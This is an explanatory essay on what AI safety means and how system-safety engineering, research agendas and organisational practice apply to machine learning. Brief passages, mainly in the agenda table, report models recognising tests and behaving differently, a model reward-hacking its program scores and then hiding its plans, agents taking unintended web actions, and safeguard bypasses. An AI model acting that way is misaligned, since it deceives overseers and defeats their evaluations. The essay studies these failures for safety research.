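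The part on safeguards is now called "Risk management", and has chapters on institutional challenges and on making society more resilient. The report's contributors also changed. Shalaleh Rismani, who led several of the hazard-analysis studies, was a core writer, and Dobbe was an informal reviewer. The US nominated a member of the 2025 panel but is not on the 2026 list.

The second edition moved towards system safety in its methods but covered fewer kinds of harm. It also reported that testing had become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Computer Weekly quotes its warning of an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark scores alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. A system-safety engineer would expect this gap because a benchmark leaves out most of the system.

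### Dobbe's reply

Dobbe published his reply on 5 February 2025, a week after the first edition. He objects that the report's glossary limits a system to its software. The glossary defines a system as one or more models combined with components such as interfaces and content filters, and leaves out the people who use them. It defines an AI system's safety as the avoidance of harmful outputs.

In Dobbe's view, this confuses safety with the reliability of the model. People who want to persecute a minority can do grave harm with a facial-recognition system because it is accurate. Conversely, an AI weather forecast can be wrong without endangering an aircraft, because pilots receive updated measurements and train for sudden weather changes.

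Dobbe's criticism of the glossary is fair, although the definition does mention malicious use and damaging malfunctions in high-stakes settings, which he accepts as a starting point. He is less convincing when he treats the sentence about training methods as a case of the same confusion. The International AI Safety Report states there that no method can "reliably prevent" unsafe actions. This describes how often a safeguard works, which an engineer who fully understood Leveson's work would still want to know.

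Dobbe also applies Leveson's "curse of flexibility" to generative AI. The strength of steel limits what a bridge designer can add, but a programmer can nearly always add another feature or patch, so the limit becomes people's ability to understand the result. Leveson thinks the worst problems arise when nobody has worked out what the software must and must not do. Dobbe calls generative AI the epitome of this curse, because developers cannot explain how their models work and use filters and further training to correct the outputs.

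Other companies then build products on these models, which separates the people who made the software from those who know the hospital or office where it will run. In the Dutch benefits scandal, a similar separation between offices led to fraud accusations based on a ticked box. But the curse does not prove that every added layer is bad. Software that stops an agent from submitting web forms is also a patch, and it is easy to understand.

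Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He argues that no model is safe in isolation, but that is as true of a door sensor as of a chatbot, so it isn't a reason to treat general-purpose AI differently. He also argues that making systems more general adds complexity and hazards. That would make safety harder to achieve, but it wouldn't make the idea of safe general-purpose AI contradictory. His practical advice is more moderate than his conclusion. For many safety-critical uses, he recommends choosing simpler models that engineers can analyse.

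### Does a model take its dispositions with it?

Developers could answer that a model keeps its dispositions wherever it is deployed. If it tends to help people make bombs, it will tend to do so in both a homework app and a customer-service chatbot, so the developer should correct the tendency once, in the model itself. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, give some support to this view when they point out that language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that their training data contains such texts.

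Habli (2025) notes in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* that companies that buy access to a model often cannot see enough of the model and its data to assess how likely harm is. Habli's example is a model that recommends unsafe medication because it learned from promotional material. The company using the model often cannot correct such a problem itself. A hospital, for instance, could check the recommendations but could not remove the promotional material from the training data.

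A simple formula shows how work on the model and work on its surroundings combine:

P(harm) = P(bad output) × P(nobody stops it | bad output)

Suppose a model gives a dangerous dose in one answer out of 1,000. In a hospital, a pharmacist catches 99% of these errors, so one answer in 100,000 causes harm. In a consumer app with no check, one in 1,000 does. The developer can halve the risk in both places by halving the model's error rate, which no single customer could do. But the app would still be 100 times as dangerous as the hospital, because no one checks its answers.

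The two factors can also affect each other. If the pharmacist relaxes because errors have become rarer, and misses 3% of them instead of 1%, the hospital's risk rises from 10 to 15 in a million. Vasquez's inattention in the Uber car shows that this concern is realistic.

How far a model's dispositions carry over from one setting to another is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies. A model that recognises tests may behave well in them and badly elsewhere. But in its investigation, Anthropic found the same persistence behind most of its agents' unintended actions on different websites, which is evidence that dispositions do carry over. Even so, the company's most reliable remedy was to cut off internet access, a change to the system around the model.

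Some safety work should be done on the model itself, especially where an output would be dangerous in almost any setting, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. Information about a lethal dose is different, because a nurse may need it but a suicidal teenager must not get it. Dobbe partly accepts the case for work on the model, since he grants that training can make a model more reliable and denies only that it can establish safety. Aviation regulators similarly certify engines separately from aeroplanes. Certifying an engine does not establish that the aeroplane is safe, but people do not call "safe engine" an oxymoron.

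### Competing definitions

Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The word "use" extends the definition to the setting in which AI is used, including other software and staff shortages that make doctors rely too heavily on a tool. "Unacceptable" raises the questions of acceptable to whom, and compared with what. Habli wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to help answer these questions. Khlaaf and Myers West take a similar position on risk thresholds.

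Under this definition, general-purpose models are hard to assess but not unsafe by nature. Habli observes that developers often deliberately avoid specifying a model's purpose, which leaves engineers with no clear requirements to test against before release.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini, two philosophers, define the research field instead. In their view, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. One can accept this and Habli's definition together, since Habli describes a condition that a system in use may or may not meet. Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge definitions by whether they explain what unites existing research and whether they help reduce harm. (If "safe" is as vague as Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz argued, no definition will settle every case.)

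They reject defining the field by catastrophic risks from future systems. Much of the field's central research, such as work on robustness or on how models process information, uses existing models and applies to small harms as well as large ones. A field limited to catastrophic risks would accept a paper on these topics if it included a paragraph about future systems, but might ignore the same experiment without that paragraph. Companies could also talk about distant catastrophes while resisting rules for their current products.

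They also reject defining the field by the methods of safety engineering, because that would exclude proposals to license large models and philosophical work on whether intelligent agents have reasons to seek power. This is a good objection to a narrow view of engineering, but it mostly doesn't apply to Leveson's. She treats regulators and laws as parts of the control structure, so her method is meant to examine things like licensing schemes. The work on power-seeking fits her method less easily, although it could help analysts identify hazards.

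Supporters of the catastrophic conception give these risks priority because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini summarise the argument, more capable systems will pursue longer-term goals with less supervision. Developers may specify those goals badly, and almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so the systems could come into conflict with people. The harm might also be permanent. Human extinction would leave nobody to learn from it, whereas investigators learned from Elaine Herzberg's death and Uber changed its software.

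A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which would justify putting this work first. A chance of one in 100,000 amounts to 80,000, and the case for automatic priority is much weaker. Nobody has the data to determine which probability is closer to the truth.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that a field devoted to reducing harm would still put catastrophes first, but only if work on them had the most merit. They suspect that it does not. The principle is reasonable, but they also argue that research on existing systems is easier to assess. A funder who favoured such research for that reason could neglect a larger danger because progress on it is harder to measure.

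Their contrast between present harms and future catastrophes also quickly became outdated. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out, through testing, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

### Which harms should count?

*Risk of What?*, by Fearnley, Cairns, Habli and seven colleagues at York (2025), proposes a middle position. It starts from the traditional concern with physical harm to people, property and the environment. It would add psychological harm to safety assessments but exclude systemic harms, such as discrimination across a society or the erosion of democratic norms.

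They treat social media as a precedent. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological", and Australia decided in 2024 to ban children under 16 from social media. For AI, they cite a study in which chatbots promoted eating disorders in response to 23% of test prompts. They also discuss Dora, an automated assistant that consults patients by telephone for Britain's National Health Service. If Dora handles all the easy cases, clinicians will see only the difficult ones and may burn out sooner. As with the Mars lander, harm could follow even though the software did what its designers wanted.

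Fearnley and colleagues count any emotional or mental suffering or distress as psychological harm. This threshold is low, but a system is unsafe only if the risk is unacceptable, so one irritating answer would not make a chatbot unsafe. To show that existing methods can handle such harm, they draw a "bow-tie" diagram. An unwanted event, such as an abusive answer, goes in the middle. Its causes and the measures to prevent it go on the left, and its consequences and the measures to limit them go on the right.

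They exclude systemic harms because these develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy, which makes their risk extremely hard to analyse. They also worry about asking safety engineers to prevent every undesirable outcome, and quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who compares this to making America's workplace-safety agency responsible for discrimination and layoffs.

The worry about overload is sensible, but the claim that existing methods cannot handle systemic harms is too strong. Rismani and her colleagues found social and ethical problems with both FMEA and STPA, and the STPA of drug scores raised doubts about a whole public policy. The boundary is also less clear than it looks. Fearnley and colleagues mention false accusations of debt as a likely cause of psychological harm. The benefits scandal would therefore count as a safety problem because of the families' distress,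 but the discrimination behind it would not. An analyst who wanted to prevent the distress would still have to investigate the discrimination.

The table applies these positions to some examples.

| Example | York: physical and psychological harm | Harding and Kirk-Giannini: any harm | Catastrophic risk only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test car kills a pedestrian | Yes | Yes | No |
| A chatbot encourages an eating disorder | Yes | Yes | No |
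| A fraud model flags migrants more often | Only for the distress or injury that results | Yes | No |
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Yes, though Habli treats deliberate attacks as a matter of security | Yes | Yes |
| An agency refuses to explain a score that harmed nobody | No | No | No |

The last row shows that even the broadest of these definitions, Harding and Kirk-Giannini's, excludes work that pursues transparency or justice for its own sake.

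### Concept creep

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. "Bullying", for example, originally meant repeated, intentional aggression by a more powerful child. It came to include new kinds of behaviour, such as aggression online and among adults at work (horizontal creep), and milder behaviour, such as acts that were not repeated or intended (vertical creep).

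Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "safety" has widened beyond its traditional engineering definition. They say it has expanded horizontally to include systemic injustice and existential risk, and vertically to include harm to everyday mental wellbeing, where engineers used to consider only severe psychological injury. They attribute the change largely to the technology, since chatbots, unlike components such as valves, can affect their users' moods.

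Fearnley and Habli see two benefits. Analysts who consider more kinds of harm are more likely to notice how those harms interact. Developers also have to state in their safety cases which harms they mean, for whom they have reduced them, and what they traded off. The drawbacks include disputes within the field about what belongs in it. Combining safety with other qualities can also make safety harder to measure, which makes it easier for a company to present a general model improvement as progress on safety. Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

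The gain for safety cases is doubtful, because a narrower word would have required less explanation in the first place. Existential risk is also an awkward example of creep. Human extinction is physical harm to people on the largest possible scale, so much of what Fearnley and Habli call a new kind of harm is an old kind made more severe. (They reply in part that these risks include the loss of human agency as well as death.)

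The history also depends on whether it starts with engineers' use of "safety" or with the phrase "AI safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that "AI safety" has referred to catastrophe since the phrase was first used and later expanded to include bias, although engineers' "safety" may have expanded to include extinction. Fearnley and Habli rely on examples from papers and policy documents, but a count of how people used the phrase each year would be a better test of how its meaning changed.

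### The renamed institutes

The meaning of safety can also narrow. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 with a broad remit. The institute's early description of "safety-relevant properties", which Fearnley and Habli quote, covered psychological effects, manipulation, influence on democracy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination.

In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In its announcement, the government emphasised chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, nevertheless said the institute's work would not change.

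The US AI Safety Institute described its purpose as advancing "the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI" (quoted in Harding and Kirk-Giannini). In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included making voluntary agreements with developers, testing for "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and assessing foreign AI systems. The department also wanted the center to resist what it saw as burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

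| | Original description | Emphasis after the 2025 renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Societal harms, including bias and discrimination, among the properties to evaluate | Security and crime; no focus on bias |
| United States | Risks of advanced AI in general | National security, voluntary standards and American competitiveness |

Neither new remit matches any of the definitions above. "Security" suggests protection from people with bad intentions, and under Habli's distinction it would leave out accidents. But the British institute still provides part of the secretariat for Bengio's report, which covers malfunctions and effects on jobs as well as attacks.

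The change of definition matters to researchers who study bias in welfare software, because the British institute's original remit clearly included that subject and the 2025 announcement removed it from the institute's focus. Testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack falls within the institute's work under either name.

The change in wording should not be read as the cause of the change in priorities. In the American case, Donald Trump had returned to office in January 2025 with a plan to reduce regulation of AI before the institute was renamed. Comparing the institutes' budgets, staff and published tests before and after 2025 would give better evidence of what changed.

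## Research agendas for safe learning systems

Although researchers disagree about what AI safety means, several groups have published lists of open problems to guide future work. The National Academies committee wrote one for machines that can physically injure people, such as self-driving cars and industrial robots.

### The National Academies' diagnosis

The committee begins with perception, which it expects will never be perfect. Fog, darkness and distance make images ambiguous, and the people who label training images sometimes misplace or omit the box around an object. A car that cannot identify something 100 metres ahead should therefore slow down and check again at closer range, perhaps with brighter headlights. Traditional safety engineers, by contrast, try to remove as much uncertainty as they can.

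The same weakness affects the component that must detect when a machine leaves its operational design domain. A car allowed to drive only on motorways, by day and in good weather, can check its position by satellite, but it needs a camera and probably a learned model to check for fog. If that model misses the fog, the car keeps driving in conditions where its pedestrian detector is least reliable.

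Even inside the domain, many machines work in "open worlds", where new kinds of object keep appearing. A novelty detector compares the network's internal representation of an object with those of familiar objects. But a network learns only the features that its training task requires, and these may not distinguish new objects from familiar ones. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, describes an experiment in which he and a colleague trained a network on six kinds of object and then showed it four new kinds. The network represented many of the new objects so similarly to familiar ones that a detector using those representations could not pick them out.

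Engineers can estimate a novelty detector's error rate by testing it on unfamiliar objects left out of the training data. The estimate is valid only if those objects resemble the ones that turn up later, and the committee points out that nobody can check this before the machine is in use. The committee therefore wants an "outer loop", in which engineers keep collecting data on new objects, retraining the model and adjusting the control software.

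The committee concludes that this requires "a new engineering discipline", in which machine-learning researchers study whole systems and safety engineers learn the peculiarities of machine learning. One approach it favours begins with a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a crosswalk. Each scenario has its own accuracy requirement, so training cannot trade accuracy in a rare, dangerous scenario for accuracy in common ones. The committee also suggests having several teams write the requirements independently and treating agreement between them as a good sign. This is sensible, though teams with the same education may overlook the same scenario.

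### The ten research gaps

The National Academies committee lists ten research gaps, the first two of which concern data. Engineers usually train on whatever data they can find, but a safety engineer would first specify how many examples each scenario needs and what must vary among them. A learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of examples, helps estimate how many are needed. If the error rate is 8% with 10,000 pictures and halves with every tenfold increase, reaching 1% will take 10 million. The committee also wants public test collections that state how severe the harm would be in each scenario. A model would pass only if its risk stayed tolerable under every plausible mix of scenarios.

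Gap 3 is learning under changing conditions. A single model that handles all conditions may be so cautious that it performs poorly. The committee suggests mixing several models or switching between them as conditions change. But switching depends on recognising the conditions, so the problem of detecting fog applies here too.

Gaps 4 and 5 concern shortcuts, such as using snow to identify bears. Engineers who suspect a shortcut can change the background and see whether the model's answer changes. For shortcuts that nobody suspects, researchers are developing methods that learn only causal relationships, but these often need controlled interventions that are hard to carry out in dangerous settings. Tools that highlight the part of a picture that led to an answer also help, but someone has to study the results, which takes too long for a large collection.

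Gaps 6 and 7 are about uncertainty. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. Methods exist for calibrating confidence in simple labels, but a car has to predict the paths of many road users at once, and there is no general way to express or calibrate that kind of uncertainty. However, the car observes the true paths a few seconds later and can use them to correct its confidence.

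The last three gaps cover verification and testing. Gap 8 is the need to extend mathematical verification to larger networks and find new approaches to it. Gap 9 is the need to test whole applications throughout their working lives, since researchers mostly test models in isolation and under expected conditions. The committee says researchers have largely ignored resilience, the ability to perform or recover in conditions that nobody predicted. Gap 10 is the need for measures specific to a task and scenario, because a general accuracy score provides little information about safety.

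ARIA has concentrated on proofs based on explicit models, while the committee considers many methods, a prudent choice when nobody knows which will work. But all ten gaps are technical, and none concerns whether a company will act on a bad test result.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a technique for expressing uncertainty in which a model outputs a set of possible answers with a stated chance that the right one is among them. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed it over decades. The committee illustrates it with pictures of a fox squirrel from Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. The set contains more answers when the picture is harder, and every set in the example includes the fox squirrel.

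Suppose engineers want sets that contain the correct label 99% of the time for a car's camera:

1. They train the model as usual and set aside 999 labelled pictures that it has not seen.
2. They give each of these pictures a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct label. A high score means a bad mistake.
3. They sort the scores and find the 990th smallest. Say it is 0.95.
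4. For each new picture, the software outputs every label that would score 0.95 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 5%.

| Label | Clear picture | Blurred picture |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 97% | 55% |
| Cyclist | 2% | 36% |
| Signpost | 0.5% | 7% |
| Animal | 0.5% | 2% |
| Output | Pedestrian | Pedestrian, cyclist or signpost |

If a new picture comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The set leaves out the correct label only if the score lands in one of the last ten places, which happens 1% of the time. In general, with *n* pictures set aside and a permitted error rate of α, the threshold is the *k*th smallest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

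The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which produces larger sets. A planner can use the sets directly, for instance by slowing down whenever a set includes "pedestrian".

The guarantee fails when the data shift, because a new picture is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Suppose 95% of the 999 pictures show daytime and 5% show night, and the sets contain the correct label for 99.9% of the daytime pictures but only 81.9% of the night ones. The average is 0.95 × 99.9% + 0.05 × 81.9% = 99%, as promised. If the car then does half its driving at night, the average falls to 90.9%, and the error rate is about nine times the intended 1%.

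The example also shows that the guarantee did not apply to night driving separately. Engineers can fix this by setting separate thresholds for day and night, which fits well with the committee's scenarios. But Angelopoulos and Bates cite proofs that a guarantee for every possible input is impossible without assumptions about the data. Some versions of the method adjust for a change in conditions by giving more weight to pictures that resemble the new conditions, but engineers then have to know how the conditions have changed.

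No version of conformal prediction can include a label that is missing from the model's list, so the method will always misclassify a new kind of vehicle or leave it without a label. For an error rate of α, it also needs at least 1/α − 1 labelled pictures. An error rate of one in a billion therefore requires about a billion labelled pictures, so conformal prediction has the same problem that makes crash rates slow to measure.

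### Safety as continual redesign

Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, thinks engineers can fit machine learning into the traditional safety process for known hazards. He argues that they should search for dangerous cases instead of waiting for them to appear. In one study he cites, researchers altered the movements of simulated vehicles to cause trouble for a self-driving system, and collisions rose by 376%. Retraining on the new cases lowered the collision rate to 17.7%, which is still high, although these situations were deliberately difficult.

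A guided search for failures exaggerates the risk, so engineers have to correct for it. In tests of a runway detector, random simulation produced failures in only 0.6% of samples, while a guided search produced them in 57.2%. Researchers weighted each failure from the guided search by how likely it was in real operation compared with the search. This gave a failure probability of 0.58%, close to the random simulation result.

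Dietterich regards design as never finished because of novel hazards. He borrows Leveson's view of safety as a control problem and counts unfamiliar objects, along with budget cuts, as disturbances that the organisation must detect and correct. Anomalies and near misses should serve as warnings, but some near misses are hard to detect. If a car must stay two metres away from pedestrians and a pedestrian jumps out of its way, the car records a distance of more than two metres and no problem. Dietterich proposes calculating what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved, a question he describes as unstudied.

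He follows the safety researcher David Woods in wanting systems to be "poised to adapt". Engineers would keep the simulations, alternatives and tools from the design process ready so that they could revisit an earlier decision when a new hazard appeared. AI could help with diagnosis and perhaps make some repairs itself, such as adding a newly discovered danger to a car's route planner.

Every redesign weakens the evidence collected so far. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that a company would have to restart its count of test miles after each change to its planning software. Engineers can quickly rerun the catalogue of scenarios in simulation, but then they rely on the simulator. Redesign can also remove protections, as Uber did when it took the second operator out of its test cars. Dietterich's proposal is a good answer to open worlds only if someone independent has to approve the changes.

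### What became of earlier agendas

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote an influential early list of research problems, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They defined an accident as a case where a designer had an objective in mind but the system produced "harmful and unexpected results". They wanted to discuss accidents without invoking superintelligence, and most of their examples involved an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

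"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also explains why simple ways to prevent side effects fail. A designer might penalise a robot for any change to its surroundings, but the robot would then try to stop people from changing them. The designer could instead penalise only changes that would not have happened if the robot had done nothing, but a robot carrying a heavy box cannot safely do nothing. ARIA's engineers faced the same question when they had to define inaction for an AI that controls a power grid.

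*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) widened the list to four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment (giving systems the right goals) and systemic safety, which includes using machine learning to defend computers. Some of the follow-up appears in two documents from conferences in Singapore, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

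| Problem | Original example or worry | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects (2016) | The robot knocks over a vase to save time | Designers still lack an agreed baseline for measuring them |
| Reward hacking (2016) | Rewarded for seeing no mess, the robot disables its vision | A model exploited flaws in the scoring of its programs; after training against this, it hid its plans |
| Scalable oversight (2016) | People cannot check everything the robot throws away | Developers use AI to supervise AI, and need ways to check the supervisors |
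| Safe exploration (2016) | The robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket | Anthropic's agents took unintended actions on real websites during tests |
| Distribution shift (2016) | Habits learned in an office are dangerous in a factory | The National Academies committee still lists it as a gap |
| Attacks on models (2021) | Defences lag behind attacks | A competition found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products |
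| Covert behaviour (2021) | A model might evade its monitors | Some models recognise tests and behave differently in them |
| Computer security (2021) | Models could make hacking easier | New models increased the vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000% |

The lists of problems in these agendas predicted well what would go wrong, but they were less successful as plans for preventing it, since all of the problems remain. Several that were once thought experiments have caused real incidents as models have become much more capable.

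The Singapore documents cover general-purpose AI and leave out policy research. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the 2025 conference, which divided technical research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The 2025 document includes a short section on system safety and calls technical solutions "necessary" but "not sufficient". The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because prevention has not kept up with misuse and malfunctions. It also says that few AI organisations undergo safety audits, and that developers could probably have prevented some recent incidents with methods they already had.

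### Raji and Dobbe's criticism

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of the 2016 problems with real cases. It treats road tests by Uber and Tesla as examples of the safe exploration problem, because the companies collected data in public with cars they expected to make mistakes. In both fatal crashes it examines, a safeguard existed but was ineffective. Uber's managers could review videos of their operators but rarely did, and the Tesla driver could override the software but had come to rely on it too much.

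Their example of side effects is a competition in which Netflix released customers' viewing records to improve its recommendations. The company had reason to expect a loss of privacy, and a lawsuit followed. For oversight, they discuss a cancer adviser that IBM built with a Houston hospital, which spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy laws prevented the use of patient records, so the system learned from guidelines and journals. Doctors revised their guidelines when regulators approved an important new drug on the basis of 55 patients, four of them with lung cancer, but so few cases would not have changed the system's advice.

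Raji and Dobbe conclude that researchers should study engineering practice as well as theory, test their categories against real cases, and include people other than the designers. The Netflix case supports the last point particularly well. The 2016 definition covers results a designer did not expect, so it leaves out harm to others that a company foresees and accepts.

The Uber case is less convincing. Raji and Dobbe write that the NTSB gave the company's inadequate safety culture as the official cause, but the agency named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's failings as contributing factors. Amodei and colleagues also use "safe exploration" more narrowly, to refer to a machine trying out actions in order to learn. An agenda for machine-learning researchers doesn't have to explain every crash. It becomes misleading only if a company assumes that solving the agenda's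 problems is enough to make a product safe.

### Six lessons from disasters

Kroll and colleagues draw six "unlearned lessons" from past disasters and argue that the same organisational conditions exist in AI companies.

| Lesson | Past case | In AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | Space shuttle Challenger | They treat a good benchmark score as safety |
| Incentives favour growth | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers cannot veto a release |
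| Permanent rush erodes safety margins | The US Navy cut safety work from the submarine Scorpion's overhaul | Talk of an "AI race"; test versions become infrastructure |
| Nobody wants bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Findings about harm go to lawyers and publicists |
| Safe components do not make a safe system | Chernobyl | Filters replace control of the whole system |
| Responsibility moves down to operators | Air France flight 447 | A "human in the loop" takes the blame |

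Silicon Valley Bank's own stress test showed that rising interest rates could hurt it. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and collapsed about two and a half years later. A better model would not have helped, because managers were willing to adjust the model to remove the warning.

Kroll and colleagues chose these cases because they ended badly, so the cases cannot show how much rushing and rewarding growth raise the risk of disaster. Many companies do both without causing one. The paper is also too harsh in saying that Hendrycks and colleagues assume AI is so new that safety must be reinvented. Hendrycks and colleagues expect older software methods not to carry over, but, like Kroll and colleagues, they recommend learning from organisations that run nuclear plants and aircraft carriers safely.

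The proposed practices include having companies appoint critics to attack safety claims, record decisions so that investigators can trace them, involve outsiders early enough to change a design, and protect employees who report hazards. Another is the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. This lets people voice doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves.

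The best-developed example comes from companies that run large websites. Managers agree in advance how much downtime is acceptable. A target of 99.9% availability, for instance, allows an "error budget" of about 43 minutes over 30 days. Once outages have used it up, the company delays new features. Managers can usually override the rule, but they then have to do something extra, such as hold a formal review. The method works because they commit themselves before a particular launch is at stake. It would be unsuitable for harms of which no amount is acceptable, such as deaths, but a company could use it for unapproved actions by its AI agents.

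Kroll and colleagues warn that managers cannot install a safety culture through such measures. In a section called "Culture is not an operating system", they follow the sociologist Susan Silbey in describing culture as growing out of an organisation's history and power relations. An appointed critic has little effect if everyone knows the objections are a formality. Engineers warned that the cold made the Challenger launch dangerous, but they had no power to stop it.

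### How to test organisational advice

If culture cannot be installed, it is difficult to test experimentally, and the recommendations may become impossible to refute. If a company adopts them and still has an accident, defenders can always say that its culture was not genuine. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the practices need validation and that a lack of accidents does not show that a company is safe.

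Counting accidents would take far too long to show whether a safety practice works. Suppose each AI company has on average one serious accident per 100 years of operation, and a practice halves that rate. A trial would need nearly 5,000 company-years in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Near misses are more common, but a rise in reported near misses may reflect either more danger or more honest reporting.

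A better test would plant known faults. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest hiding dangerous functions in models to see whether inspection tools find them, and a company could test its own review process in the same way. It could randomly assign product teams to hold premortems or follow their usual process, put a serious but contained fault in each team's test version, and record who reports it and whether the launch stops. If reviews normally stop 20% of such launches and premortems raise this to 50%, about 40 teams in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

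The experiment would also help show which of the six lessons a company most needs to learn. If nobody reports the fault, the company has a problem with perceiving risk or passing on bad news. If people report it and the launch goes ahead, the problem is incentives or haste, and more training in spotting hazards will not help. Staff who know about the trial may be unusually alert, much as some models behave better when they recognise a test. The faults would therefore have to appear rarely and without notice over a long period. An outside body should choose the faults, because managers who want a good result could pick ones that are easy to find.
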